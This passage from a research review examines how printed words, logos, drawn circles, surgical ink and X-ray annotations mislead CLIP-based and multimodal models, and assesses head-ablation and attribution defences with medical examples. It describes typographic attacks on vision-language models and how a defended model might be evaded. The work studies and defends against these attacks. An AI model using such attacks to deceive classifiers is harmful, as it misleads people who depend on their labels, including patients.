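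*Dyslexify* is simpler to set up because it requires no training, but it has to run the images through the model again for each head it tries. On one H200 graphics processor, this took about an hour for ViT-B and nearly seven hours for ViT-H. Hufe and colleagues say that a small random subset of the images selects almost the same heads. The new method runs each training image through CLIP once, stores the results and trains its dictionaries on them. Liu and colleagues compare the number of steps, not hours, so it is hard to say which method is faster in practice.

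The dictionaries may not be necessary. In a follow-up test, Liu and colleagues ranked heads by how much their output depended on the text patches. This measure predicted the benefit of suppressing each head slightly better than the text attribution score did, with a correlation of 0.65 against 0.57 for ViT-B/16. The dictionaries are useful mainly for the clarity score, which needs no images with added text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, replaces the dictionary with random directions in each head's output and applies the same attribution formula to them.

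Neither method has been tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Hufe and colleagues argue that such a test isn't feasible because an attacker can't optimise the choice of a word with gradients. That doesn't seem like a good reason to skip it, since an attacker could try a few hundred combinations of font, size, colour and position against the defended model and keep the ones that work. Liu and colleagues list warped or very faint lettering as plausible ways around their method. A faint word might also keep a head's activity below the threshold and still move the embedding enough to change a close decision.

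### Generative models

*Dyslexify* protects only the class token. Models such as LLaVA pass the patch vectors to a language model, so a written word can reach the language model even if the class token carries no trace of it. Some of the protection in these models comes from the language model. LLaVA 1.6 uses OpenAI's 336-pixel CLIP encoder, which on its own correctly names only 33.9% of the objects next to a handwritten word. LLaVA 1.6 with a 34-billion-parameter language model names 84.9%, so the encoder must still be passing on much information about the object.

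Simple remedies did not help much. Westerhoff and colleagues added the instruction "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question, and the models were about as vulnerable as before. They also trained a LLaVA model with a more robust image encoder, but the model showed no clear gain in robustness and its general performance fell.

Liu and colleagues tested more recent models on multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text. Without any defence, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 94.9% on clean images to 64.5% on the hardest set, and Gemma 3 12B from 94.6% to 46.1%. Suppressing the reading heads in the models' own image encoders raised these scores by only 1.6 and 1.4 points, and InternVL3.5-8B showed no gain. On the easier questions, suppressing a random set of heads in Gemma 3 worked about as well. Reading heads explain errors in CLIP's image embedding well, but suppressing them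 is not yet a useful defence for generative models.

### What carries over to circles and arrows

Neither *Dyslexify* nor the label-free study looked for heads that respond to drawn shapes. Liu and colleagues did repeat their text attribution test with other content in the strip beside the picture. Scrambled letter shapes produced a similar ranking of heads to real words, with a correlation of 0.98 for ViT-B/16 and 0.79 for ViT-H/14. These heads evidently respond to the look of writing even when it doesn't spell anything.

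The two models differed when the strip contained no letters. For ViT-H/14, a texture, a solid colour or a blank strip produced a ranking that was little help in choosing which heads to suppress. For ViT-B/16, a solid or blank strip worked nearly as well as real words. Some of the reading heads in the smaller model therefore seem to respond to borders and added areas in general, and a drawn line might affect the class token through them too. This is less likely in the larger model. However, a strip beside a picture is very different from a circle around a face, so these results may not apply to drawn marks.

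Zhuang and colleagues provide the closest evidence on circles themselves. They found that a red circle changes attention most in the last four layers of ViT-B/16, but this finding does not identify particular heads. The reading heads in the label-free study are also in late layers, but the highest-scoring head in *Dyslexify* is in layer 6, before the last four.

The search methods would need some changes. The attention score would be easy to reuse, since a program can paste circles at known positions and measure the attention they attract. The clarity score probably would not work, because it depends on features that the dictionaries learned from ordinary photographs. Most photographs contain no drawn marks, so the dictionaries may have no feature for a circle.

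Ablation could also do more harm with circles than with written words. A misleading word adds unwanted information, and ablating the heads that supply it can remove it. A circle that acts as a pointer mostly changes which parts of the picture the heads copy from. Those heads may also carry information about the object, so ablating them would remove that information along with the circle's influence. When a circle acts as evidence, as it may when it raises the score for "criminal", it works more like a written word, and a few heads might be responsible.

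Hufe and colleagues have released their ablated models, so other researchers can test this directly by repeating the red-circle experiments on the original and ablated versions of the same model. If the circle still helped to locate bird parts but no longer led to more criminal labels, the labeling effect would probably depend on the same heads as reading. If neither effect changed, the response to circles would have to come from elsewhere in the network.

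## Tracing a label back to the mark that caused it

Researchers who look for reading heads already know what kind of mark they want to find. In most image collections, nobody has listed the marks, and a user sees only that the model chose "garbage truck". Two methods can help find a mark that nobody suspected. BiLRP shows which regions of two images make their embeddings similar. Component attribution splits one image's embedding into parts and estimates how much each part raised a label's score.

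### Splitting a similarity into pairs of regions

An ordinary heat map gives each region of an image one score for its contribution to the output. This doesn't suit CLIP, whose output is a similarity between two inputs. A logo in the corner of a photograph adds to the similarity only if something in the other input matches it. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli et al., 2024) makes this argument. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) scores pairs of image patches and words for the same reason.

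Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed BiLRP to score pairs of regions. The idea is easiest to see in a network with one linear layer, where the embedding of an image is the sum of its pixel values $x_i$, each multiplied by a fixed vector $w_i$. The similarity of two images $x$ and $x'$ is then

$$y(x,x')=\sum_{i}\sum_{i'}(w_i\cdot w_{i'})\,x_i\,x'_{i'}$$

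Each term belongs to one pixel of the first image and one pixel of the second. A term is large only if both pixels have large values and the network turns them into similar vectors.

Deep networks aren't linear, so BiLRP works backwards through the layers using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). At each layer, LRP divides a unit's score among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a score of 0.8 and its two inputs supplied 3 and 1, they get 0.6 and 0.2. BiLRP repeats this for every number $k$ in the two embeddings and multiplies the results:

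$$R_{ii'}=\sum_k R^{(k)}_i(x)\,R^{(k)}_{i'}(x')$$

In an invented example, photographs A and B have embeddings of only two numbers, (0.7, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.4). In A, the corner of the picture supplies 0.6 of the first number and the truck 0.1. In B, the corner supplies 0.5 and the truck 0.2. The second number comes entirely from the truck in both. The similarity is $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.4=0.61$, and BiLRP splits it like this:

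| | Corner of B | Truck in B |
|---|---|---|
| Corner of A | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Truck in A | 0.05 | 0.14 |

About half of the similarity comes from the two corners. A heat map of A alone would give A's corner 0.42 but wouldn't show what that corner matched in B.

Eberle and colleagues proved that the scores add up exactly to the similarity in networks made of rectifiers (units that replace negative values with zero) with no bias terms. Most networks in use do have bias terms, so their scores match the similarity less closely. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes LRP as a linear approximation of everything the network computes. To test BiLRP, Eberle and colleagues wrote a similarity rule by hand and trained a network to reproduce it exactly, so that they knew the right explanation. BiLRP did much better than multiplying plain gradients, which get noisy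 in deep networks.

### Two garbage trucks and a copyright tag

Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to CLIP and to SimCLR and BarlowTwins, two networks trained on images alone. All three were versions of the convolutional network ResNet-50. For two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP's strongest links were between small written logos in the lower left corners, while those in SimCLR and BarlowTwins were between the trucks. All three models correctly treated the photographs as similar, so the similarity scores alone wouldn't have shown this difference. Elsewhere Kauffmann and colleagues call these logos copyright tags, which would make them irrelevant to the kind of truck pictured.

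Similarities between images also matter for labels when a user trains a linear classifier. In a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, the score of a new image with embedding $u$ is

$$f(u)=\theta+\sum_i \alpha_i\,(u\cdot u_i)$$

where the $u_i$ are the embeddings of the training images and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $\theta$. If many of the garbage trucks in the training set carry the tag, a pickup with the same tag will be similar to all of them and may get their label.

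This would explain why accuracy with CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when Kauffmann and colleagues pasted a similar logo onto all 400 test photographs of the eight kinds of truck. With BarlowTwins, accuracy stayed at 80.2%. Of CLIP's 78 errors on the photographs with logos, 43 were "garbage truck". For the other models, that label made up less than 15% of the errors, about what an even spread over the seven wrong labels would give.

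This is good evidence that the logo pushed CLIP-based classifiers towards one particular label, though it comes from ResNet-50 and not a vision transformer. The logo was not a complete surprise, because earlier work had reported that classifiers trained on labels rely on it for garbage trucks. Kauffmann and colleagues' photographs of fish are a better example of a discovery. In all three models, BiLRP linked the people holding the fish, so SimCLR and BarlowTwins also have spurious cues.

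BiLRP also relies on someone to look at the pairs and notice that a link is odd. The program merges pixels into patches and doesn't draw links with scores near zero, so the picture could omit a cue made of many weak links.

For zero-shot labels, the other input is a text. Moeller and colleagues extended pairwise scores to this case with a related method, which gives a score $A_{ij}$ to each pair of an image patch and a piece of the text. If $f(a,b)$ is the similarity of image $a$ and text $b$, the scores satisfy

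$$\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}=f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)$$

apart from a small numerical error. Here $r_a$ is a black image and $r_b$ is a text of meaningless filler. For a photograph with a red circle, the method could show whether the patches under the line match the word "missing" while the face matches "person". But the scores add up to the similarity only if the black image and the filler text have almost no similarity with anything. If the photograph scores 0.24 with "missing person" and the black image scores 0.10, the pairs account for only 0.14, assuming that the other two terms are zero.

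### Splitting an embedding into components

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, automated more of the search. They used a sparse autoencoder, similar to the dictionaries that Liu and colleagues built for individual attention heads, to rewrite the class token after the last transformer layer as

$$x=\sum_{i}a_i v_i+b+\varepsilon$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed vector of length 1, and its activation $a_i$ measures how strongly the component is present in this image. The vector $b$ is the same for every image, and $\varepsilon$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Of the 30,000 activations, the program keeps the 64 largest for each image and sets the rest to zero.

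To find out what a component responds to, a person can look at the images that activate it most. In ViT-L/14, some components respond to captions printed on images, others to watermarks or car logos. Most are harder to interpret because their top images have little in common. Components with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret (a correlation of 0.75), and they are also the most likely to affect a label.

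### Scoring a component for one image

A popular way to connect a component with a label is Logit Lens, which takes the cosine similarity between the component's direction and the text embedding. It gives the same value for every image, including those where the component is inactive. Dreyer and colleagues wanted to know how much the similarity $y$ with a text $t$ would fall in one particular image if they switched component $j$ off. They estimated this from the gradient:

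$$R_j=y(x,t)-y(x,t)\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

The gradient is the change in similarity per unit of activation, so multiplying it by the activation estimates the effect of removing the component.

An invented example with three components shows the difference. Suppose their directions are at right angles and $x$ is the final embedding, so no further processing affects the sums. The text is "missing person", and the photograph shows a circled man in a street.

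| Component | Activation | Logit Lens | Activation × Logit Lens | Activation × gradient | Actual fall when switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.011 | 0.066 |
| Street | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | -0.089 | -0.068 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.094 |

The embedding has length $\sqrt{2^2+2^2+1^2}=3$, so the similarity is $(0.30+0+0.30)/3=0.20$. Logit Lens would give the circle 0.30 even in a photograph without one. Multiplying by the activation fixes that, but it produces a tie between the person and the circle. In fact, switching off the circle lowers the similarity more. This is because the person component makes up more of the embedding's length, and without it the circle counts for more of what is left. In this simplified case, the gradient takes the length into account as follows:

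$$a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}=\frac{a_j}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(\ell_j-y\,\frac{a_j}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)$$

where $\ell_j$ is the Logit Lens value. The second term in the brackets lowers the score of a component that already dominates the embedding.

The three gradient scores are in the right order, but their sizes are wrong. The person's score is 0.011, for example, while the actual fall is 0.066. The scores add up to zero because stretching the whole embedding doesn't change a cosine, so they aren't shares of the similarity, as BiLRP's scores are. At the last layer, the exact fall would take little computation, since only a rescaling and one matrix multiplication remain and at most 64 components are active. The gradient would save more work in earlier layers.

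### Testing the scores by deletion

A component's score is faithful if it predicts what the model does when that component is switched off. Dreyer and colleagues tested this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs from 100 classes. They switched off ten components in order, starting with the highest score, and measured the similarity with the class name at each step. A faster fall in similarity means a better ranking. They also ran the test in reverse, starting with every component off and restoring the highest-scoring ones first.

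For ViT-L/14, they report that activation times gradient gave the best ranking. Their results across several models are less clear. Multiplying the activation by Logit Lens worked about as well for deleting components but often worse for restoring them. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over ten steps, generally did better once many components were off, but took about ten times as much computation. Activation alone ranked components poorly, because some of the most active ones didn't raise the similarity at all.

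Logit Lens outperformed the other methods when the researchers ranked components by their average score over randomly chosen reference images instead of images from the right class. An average score for "missing person" would similarly depend on whose photographs were included.

The deletion test checks the ranking, but it can't show that a component is named correctly or responds to only one thing. If a component responds to both red circles and traffic signs, switching it off removes both responses.

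### Four kinds of failure

To find suspicious components, Dreyer and colleagues first calculated each component's usual score for a class label, using about 200 photographs that really belonged to the class. They then looked at photographs from other classes that were nevertheless very similar to the label. If a component has a mean score of $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_j$ on the true photographs, its score on another photograph is unusual when

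$$z=\frac{R_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}>3$$

For the label "crane", meant as the bird, a component for building sites might have a mean score of 0.002 on photographs of birds, with a standard deviation of 0.004. If it scores 0.030 on a photograph of a construction crane, $z$ is 7 and the program flags it. The researchers then inspected the flagged components by hand and found four kinds of failure in ViT-B/16.

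| Kind of failure | Cases | What misleads the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous word | 76 | "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine |
| Compound noun | 78 | A picture may match only one word of a name such as "Egyptian cat" |
| Text in the image | 21 | Lettering in the picture matches the label |
| Spurious visual correlation | 57 | Something else in the picture often appears with the object |

Two thirds of these 232 cases come from the wording of the label, so the mark may not be what caused a wrong label on a marked image. The counts don't show how often each kind of error happens, because one case can cover many photographs or a few. The search also covered only a fifth of ImageNet's training photographs. Drawn shapes are not among the four kinds, but a search of ordinary photographs would probably miss them even if the model responds strongly to circles.

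### Text labels compared with trained classifiers

Dreyer and colleagues used these cases to compare text labels with linear classifiers trained on the same models' image embeddings. They measured how often a true photograph of the class scored higher than a misleading one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Text labels were more robust to spurious correlations than the classifiers, but much worse with ambiguous words and with text in images. Larger models did better overall.

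This makes sense because the two kinds of classifier get their weights from different sources. A classifier trained on photographs of birds labelled "crane" never receives the word as input, so the word's double meaning does no harm. But it can pick up anything else those photographs share. Classifiers trained on medical images picked up written annotations on X-rays and a reddish tint in pictures of skin lesions.

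The size of the differences is hard to judge because of how the researchers collected the cases. They looked for photographs that were misclassified using text labels, which puts text labels at a disadvantage. But the spurious group includes 50 artefacts that other researchers had found in ImageNet, and these are likely to mislead a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The comparison supports the claim that the two approaches make different types of error, but it doesn't show which makes fewer errors on a new collection.

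Better wording helps with some failures. The next table gives the change in the same measure, with standard errors, when the researchers put the label into sentences such as "an image of a …", used ImageNet's full class name instead of only the part before the first comma, or did both.

| Kind of failure | Sentence | Full name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous word | +0.020 ± 0.032 | +0.135 ± 0.028 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
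| Compound noun | -0.001 ± 0.022 | +0.060 ± 0.020 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Text in the image | +0.063 ± 0.033 | +0.068 ± 0.038 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Spurious correlation | -0.002 ± 0.011 | -0.001 ± 0.011 | -0.005 ± 0.012 |

Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a longer label is a weaker match for a short printed word. The gain from sentences alone is less than two standard errors, so for text in images only the combined change is convincing. Rewording did not help with spurious correlations, so it may not help when a circle is the spurious cue.

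### What a heat map on a circle leaves open

Suppose a red circle raises CLIP's score for "missing person", and a heat map highlights the circle's outline. The circle may have served as evidence for the label, or it may have directed CLIP to a man who looks lost. The score depends on the outline's pixels in both cases, so the heat map can highlight the outline in either one.

A heat map can also miss the circle. Some methods treat the attention weights as fixed and credit each patch with its weight times its content. If the face's weight is 0.2 without the circle and 0.5 with it, and its content contributes 0.3 per unit of weight, the credit to the face rises from 0.06 to 0.15. The map then shows a bright face and perhaps nothing on the circle's line, although the circle caused the whole increase.

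Maps of the attention weights would show the shift, but not what the heads copied. Moeller and colleagues note that several studies dispute whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour. They also cite a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that attribution methods have fundamental limits.

Component scores could be somewhat better at distinguishing marks that act as evidence from marks that act as pointers. The circle probably acted as evidence if a component for red circles has a high score for "missing person", and as a pointer if only the components for the man's appearance change. But Dreyer and colleagues analysed only the last layer, and they acknowledge that this may miss earlier processing. By the last layer, the network may already have merged the circle and the man into something like "person in trouble".

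### Components without a name, or with the wrong one

Component scores can trace a label to a drawn circle only if one of the components represents the circle. Dreyer and colleagues trained their autoencoder on ImageNet photographs, which probably include few drawn circles. The circle's effect may therefore be spread across components for red objects and round ones, or be left in $\varepsilon$, the remainder that isn't tied to any named concept. Of the 30,000 components they obtained for ViT-L/14, only 17,455 were active in at least 20 images, the minimum for their interpretability analysis.

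The names come from another contrastive model, MobileCLIP-S2. The program averages its embeddings of a component's top images to get $\bar u_j$, and compares the average with each name $t$ on a list:

$$s_j(t)=\cos(\bar u_j,t)-\cos(\bar u_j,t_{\text{empty}})$$

Subtracting the similarity with an empty text corrects for images that match any text fairly well. The component gets the name with the highest $s_j$, even if no name on the list fits.

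Components that affect a label but match none of the expected names count as unexpected, and the researchers inspect them. This works well for a watermark component when the list contains only animals and objects, but it could fail for a circle. If MobileCLIP-S2 has also learned to link circled people with crime, and the list includes "criminal", a component for red circles could get that name. It would then appear to be a valid basis for the label "criminal", and the researchers would have no reason to inspect it. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that spurious correlations may affect the naming model.

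Liu and colleagues used DINOv2 to solve a similar problem. It could group the top images without this bias, but it has no text network, so it can't name the groups. It is safer for a person to look at the images, at least for the highest-scoring components.

### Explanations in CLIP's own words

The same problem affects any explanation that relies on CLIP's text embeddings to describe what CLIP has seen. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes attention heads by finding the texts that best match their outputs. Many heads had a clear role, such as shape or location, and the researchers used this to remove some spurious features, so the descriptions can still help find bad cues.

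Marks make descriptions in CLIP's own words less reliable, because a mark can move the image embedding towards words that don't describe the picture, such as the "toddler" that appeared when Chew and colleagues circled a dog. For a clock with a note reading "taxi", the description might list "taxi" without showing whether CLIP detected a cab or the written word. These descriptions are accurate about the embedding, so they are useful for predicting which label CLIP will choose. However, they are weak evidence about what is in the photograph, and they can't independently check the label, because the label comes from the same text embeddings.

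### Why the mark itself has to change

Showing that a mark caused a label requires comparing the same image with and without the mark. Kauffmann and colleagues did this in their truck experiment, so differences in the kind of truck, the background or the lighting can't explain the change in the labels.

In their fish experiment, SimCLR was about as accurate on photographs with people (78.6%) as on those without (78.4%), after adjusting for how common each kind of fish was. Comparing the 78.6% only with the model's 82.2% accuracy on all the test photographs would have made it look as if the people misled the model, as BiLRP had suggested. BarlowTwins was less accurate with people present (75.6%) than without (81.1%), as expected. But the two groups contained different photographs, and fish that people hold up for the camera may be harder or easier to recognise for other reasons.

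Switching off a component is also an intervention, but it changes the model instead of the picture, and the component may encode more than the mark. Pasting a logo onto a picture of a pickup can show that the logo changes the label to "garbage truck", but not that real garbage trucks were labeled correctly because of the tag. Testing that would require painting over the tags in the original photographs and classifying the photographs again.

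## Marks in medical images

Clinical staff often mark an image because of something they have found. A surgeon outlines a mole in ink because she plans to remove it. A sonographer measures a lump by placing calipers at its edges, and these appear as small crosses on the ultrasound image. A classifier trained on such images can learn to detect the ink or the crosses instead of the disease.

Other marks reveal where an image comes from. A radiographer puts an "L" or "R" on an X-ray to show which side of the patient is which, and the style and position of the letter vary between hospitals. The letter has nothing to do with disease, but if most of the healthy people in a dataset come from one hospital and most of the sick ones from another, its style predicts who is sick.

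| Mark | Why it is there | What it can give away |
|---|---|---|
| "L" or "R" on an X-ray | Shows the patient's left or right side | The hospital |
| Other text on an X-ray, such as "portable" | Records how staff took the image | How ill the patient was, since staff often X-ray very sick people in bed |
| Calipers on an ultrasound image | Measure a structure | That the sonographer found something worth measuring |
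| Ink on the skin | Shows a surgeon where to cut | That a doctor was suspicious |
| Ruler next to a skin lesion | Shows its size | That somebody wanted the size on record |
| Arrow in a published figure | Points readers to a finding | That there is a finding, and where |

In a review of the Clever Hans effect in medical imaging, McNichol, Parvataneni and colleagues (2024) describe such cues as a significant obstacle to reliable systems.

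### Surgical ink and harmless moles

The problem is older than medical versions of CLIP. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) studied a convolutional network for recognising melanoma. They note that the network already had approval as a medical device for the European market. They used three sets of magnified skin images, each with 130 lesions of the type that includes moles and melanomas. The marks were in gentian violet, a purple surgical ink.

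The network gave harmless moles higher melanoma scores when there was ink on the skin, and so raised more false alarms. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports a significant loss of specificity, the share of harmless lesions that a classifier correctly clears.

A likely explanation is that doctors had marked suspicious lesions more often than harmless ones in the training images. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a later study that kept images with surgical markings, mentions the similar risk that doctors may be more likely to outline thick melanomas. But the ink could also look like the dark pigment of a melanoma, which would produce the same false alarms even if the training images had no ink on them.

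### Text on X-rays in a COVID-19 classifier

Kauffmann and colleagues provide the clearest example with a contrastive model. They built a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions.

The experiment imitated the early months of the pandemic, when researchers had few scans of infected patients and had to combine whatever collections they could find. One collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had 2,597 X-rays dating from 1992 to 2015, so none of them can show COVID-19. The other was a public collection from many sources, with 342 positive and 193 negative X-rays. Kauffmann and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to PubMedCLIP's embeddings of the X-rays, keeping each patient's images together in either the training set or the test set.

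The test set had equal numbers of positive and negative images, and balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two groups.

| Test images | Positive | Negative | Balanced accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 | 70 | 88.6% | 14% |
| Mixed-source collection | 70 | 25 | 75.2% | 40% |
| NIH collection | 0 | 45 | 100% (negatives only) | 0% |

The overall result looks good for a classifier trained on only 272 positive images. But all the false positives came from the mixed-source collection, where the classifier wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative images. (The overall figures imply that it recognised 64 of the 70 positive images. That would give 75.7% for the mixed-source collection, slightly more than the reported 75.2%.)

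A simple rule shows how little the 88.6% means. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and only works out which collection an X-ray came from, calling every NIH image negative and every other image positive. It gets all 70 positive images right and 45 of the 70 negative ones, so its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{70}{70}+\frac{45}{70}\right)=82.1\%$$

The real classifier is only 6.5 points better than this rule. It must be using something besides the source, because the rule would get only 50% on the mixed-source images. That extra information could be signs of disease or finer differences between the marks.

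Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP, which identifies the regions that make two images' embeddings similar, to pairs of COVID-positive X-rays embedded by PubMedCLIP. The strongest links were between text-like annotations on the two images. PubMedCLIP correctly represented these X-rays as similar, but the similarity came more from their lettering than from the patients' lungs. The embeddings also clustered more by image source than by diagnosis. PubMedCLIP had this property before anyone trained a COVID-19 classifier on it.

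Heat maps of the finished classifier suggest why the errors were so uneven. Annotations strongly supported its positive predictions, but annotations consistently located in the upper right corner supported its negative ones. NIH images made up 94% of the negative training examples, so the classifier probably learned to treat NIH-style lettering as a sign of no COVID-19. A healthy person's X-ray from another hospital lacks that lettering, so it looks less negative to the classifier.

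This explanation is plausible, but Kauffmann and colleagues report no test in which they painted over the annotations and classified the X-rays again. The two collections may also differ in scanners, image processing and patients' other illnesses. The heat maps show that the annotations contributed to the scores, but not how many of the ten false positives would disappear without them. The 40% figure is also rough, since a sample of 25 images is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 59%.

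The work later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

### A red tint that hides melanomas

Dreyer and colleagues did change the images in their medical experiment, but the cue they changed was background color, not a mark. They trained a linear classifier to separate melanomas from other skin lesions, using embeddings from WhyLesionCLIP, a contrastive model for skin images. They then split the embeddings into components with a sparse autoencoder. Two of the most influential components responded to a red or pink tint in the background, which the classifier associated with lesions other than melanoma.

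A tint is an image artefact, not an annotation, since nobody draws it. It can come from the lighting, the camera or the surrounding skin. The experiment is still relevant to marks because a classifier can learn to rely on a stamp or a pen line in its training images in the same way.

Dreyer and colleagues added red to the test images and classified them again:

| Share classified correctly | Melanomas | Other lesions | Average of the two |
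|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 80.5% | 68.1% | 74.3% |
| Red added | 59.9% | 82.8% | 71.4% |

The average fell by only 3 points, but the share of melanomas that the classifier missed doubled, from 19.5% to 40.1%. In a clinic with few melanomas, overall accuracy would improve. If 100 of 1,000 lesions were melanomas, adding red would raise missed melanomas from about 20 to 40 but reduce false alarms from 287 to 155, so accuracy would rise from 69% to 81%. A hospital that checks only overall accuracy after buying a new camera could easily overlook the increase in missed melanomas.

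### How the correction works

To correct the classifier, Dreyer and colleagues made the red component useless as a clue during training. They compared images that strongly activated the component with images that barely did, which gave them a direction $d$ in embedding space. They then added random amounts of $d$ to the training embeddings and trained a new classifier.

The algebra is easiest for a classifier that minimises squared error. Let $u$ be an embedding, $y$ its correct label, and $w$ and $b$ the classifier's weights and constant. If the random amount $\eta$ has a mean of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$, the average error is

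$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(y-w\cdot(u+\eta d)-b\big)^2\right]=\big(y-w\cdot u-b\big)^2+\sigma^2\,(w\cdot d)^2$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary training error. The second is a penalty that grows with $w\cdot d$, which measures how much the classifier's score depends on redness. Training therefore pushes that dependence towards zero unless using redness reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds. Other training losses lead to different formulas, but random noise along a direction reduces a classifier's dependence on that direction in much the same way.

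Adding red lowered the original classifier's accuracy on melanomas by 20.6 points (standard error 2.1), but by only 5.1 points (standard error 2.0) after the correction. The improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

As a side effect of the correction, the red component counted slightly in favour of melanoma instead of against it. Dreyer and colleagues note that this is medically valid if the component responds to the lesion itself, because some melanomas lack dark pigment and look pink or red. Removing all information about redness would therefore be a mistake. A pen mark can pose the same problem if the ink covers part of the lesion.

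The method changes only the classifier, not WhyLesionCLIP, so another hospital that trains its own classifier on the same embeddings could run into the same problem and would have to correct it again.

### Wrong words on skin images

Hufe and colleagues tested how written marks affect WhyLesionCLIP, which builds on an OpenCLIP ViT-L model. They printed the name of a wrong diagnosis on each image and had the model classify the image by comparing it with text labels. Then they applied *Dyslexify*, their method for switching off the attention heads that pass written words to the class token.

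| Image collection | Accuracy with no added text | Accuracy with a wrong word | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | 77.8% → 77.5% | 55.2% → 70.9% | 70% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% → 84.4% | 62.1% → 81.4% | 88% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% → 32.5% | 19.7% → 26.5% | 55% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% → 40.2% | 19.5% → 24.4% | 31% |

The arrows show accuracy before and after the heads were switched off. On ISIC 2019, a single printed word was enough to reduce the model's accuracy to 55.2%, which is not much better than chance because the only labels were "benign" and "malignant". The paper gives the largest loss as 22.1 points, but the figures for ISIC 2019 differ by 22.6.

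The defence worked well on ISIC 2019 and Melanoma but less well on BCN20k and HAM10k. BCN20k has eight possible diagnoses and HAM10k has seven, and the model was poor at telling them apart even without added text. An accuracy of 32% or 36% is too low for clinical use, so the results on ISIC 2019 and Melanoma matter more.

Hufe and colleagues used ISIC 2019, which includes images from BCN20k and HAM10k, to choose which heads to switch off. The table therefore doesn't show how well the defence would work on images from an unrelated hospital. Choosing heads is a small adjustment compared with retraining a model, so the overlap may not matter much, but a test on new images would be easy to run.

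They describe such attacks as a realistic threat in medicine. I'm less sure, because someone who can write on a patient's image can probably also replace the image or edit the report. Ordinary notes seem a more common danger. For example, a family doctor might type "benign naevus" on a photograph before sending it to a specialist. If the specialist's model reads the note, its output may only repeat the family doctor's opinion.

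The amount of text in the training images may also affect how well a medical model detects printed words. Hufe and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect such words from the embeddings of WhyLesionCLIP and WhyXrayCLIP, a similar model for X-rays. The words were easier to detect in the X-ray model. They suggest this is because X-rays often have an "R" or another marker on them, while skin images have less text. But they report no accuracy figures for WhyXrayCLIP with misleading words, so we don't know whether it would also make more mistakes.

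### Arrows in medical exam questions

Marks can also inflate the scores of generative models on medical exams. Many exam questions use images from textbooks and journals, where an arrow may already point to the abnormality. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked six collections of multiple-choice questions for such cues. GPT-5.4 inspected 13,940 images and found manual marks or overlays on 4,970 (36%).

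Most of these marks don't reveal an answer. Wang and colleagues narrowed 2,605 candidates to 856 with added marks that showed where the relevant finding was but weren't needed to answer the question. From these they produced 200 pairs of images, one with the mark and one with it edited out. The editing program changed only a small area around each mark, and reviewers judged 45 of 46 sampled edits medically valid.

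Each model then answered both versions of every question ten times. The table shows the change in accuracy when the marks were gone.

| Model | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | -0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | -0.05 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | -0.40 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | -0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | -1.50 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | -3.20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | -3.55 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | -3.75 |

The largest change equals seven or eight of the 200 questions, and the smallest equals a tenth of a question. With so few questions, the smaller changes could easily be due to chance. The changes also show no clear pattern by model size, since GPT-5.4-mini lost much more than the larger GPT-5.4 or the smaller GPT-5.4-nano. The effect on a whole exam would be smaller, because these 200 questions come from the group where marks should help the most.

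A model's explanation is a poor guide to whether the model needed the mark, since a model can apparently mention an arrow in its explanation and still answer correctly without it. GPT-5.4 judged from the explanations that the two MedGemma models used the mark about 41% of the time, yet their average accuracy rose by 0.23 points when the marks were removed.

Written marks were a rarer but more direct problem. Wang and colleagues examined 7,706 questions and found 65 (less than 1%) where text in the image revealed or strongly hinted at the answer. They could fix only 15 of these by editing the image. In many of the others, the text was a label the question needed.

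Marks also matter less than the wording of the questions. A group of 13 open-model configurations averaged 62.6% with the images and 54.0% without them, so even removing every arrow would leave most of the problem. Wang and colleagues therefore also filtered and edited the text when they built MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 harder questions on which models without the image scored 5.2%.

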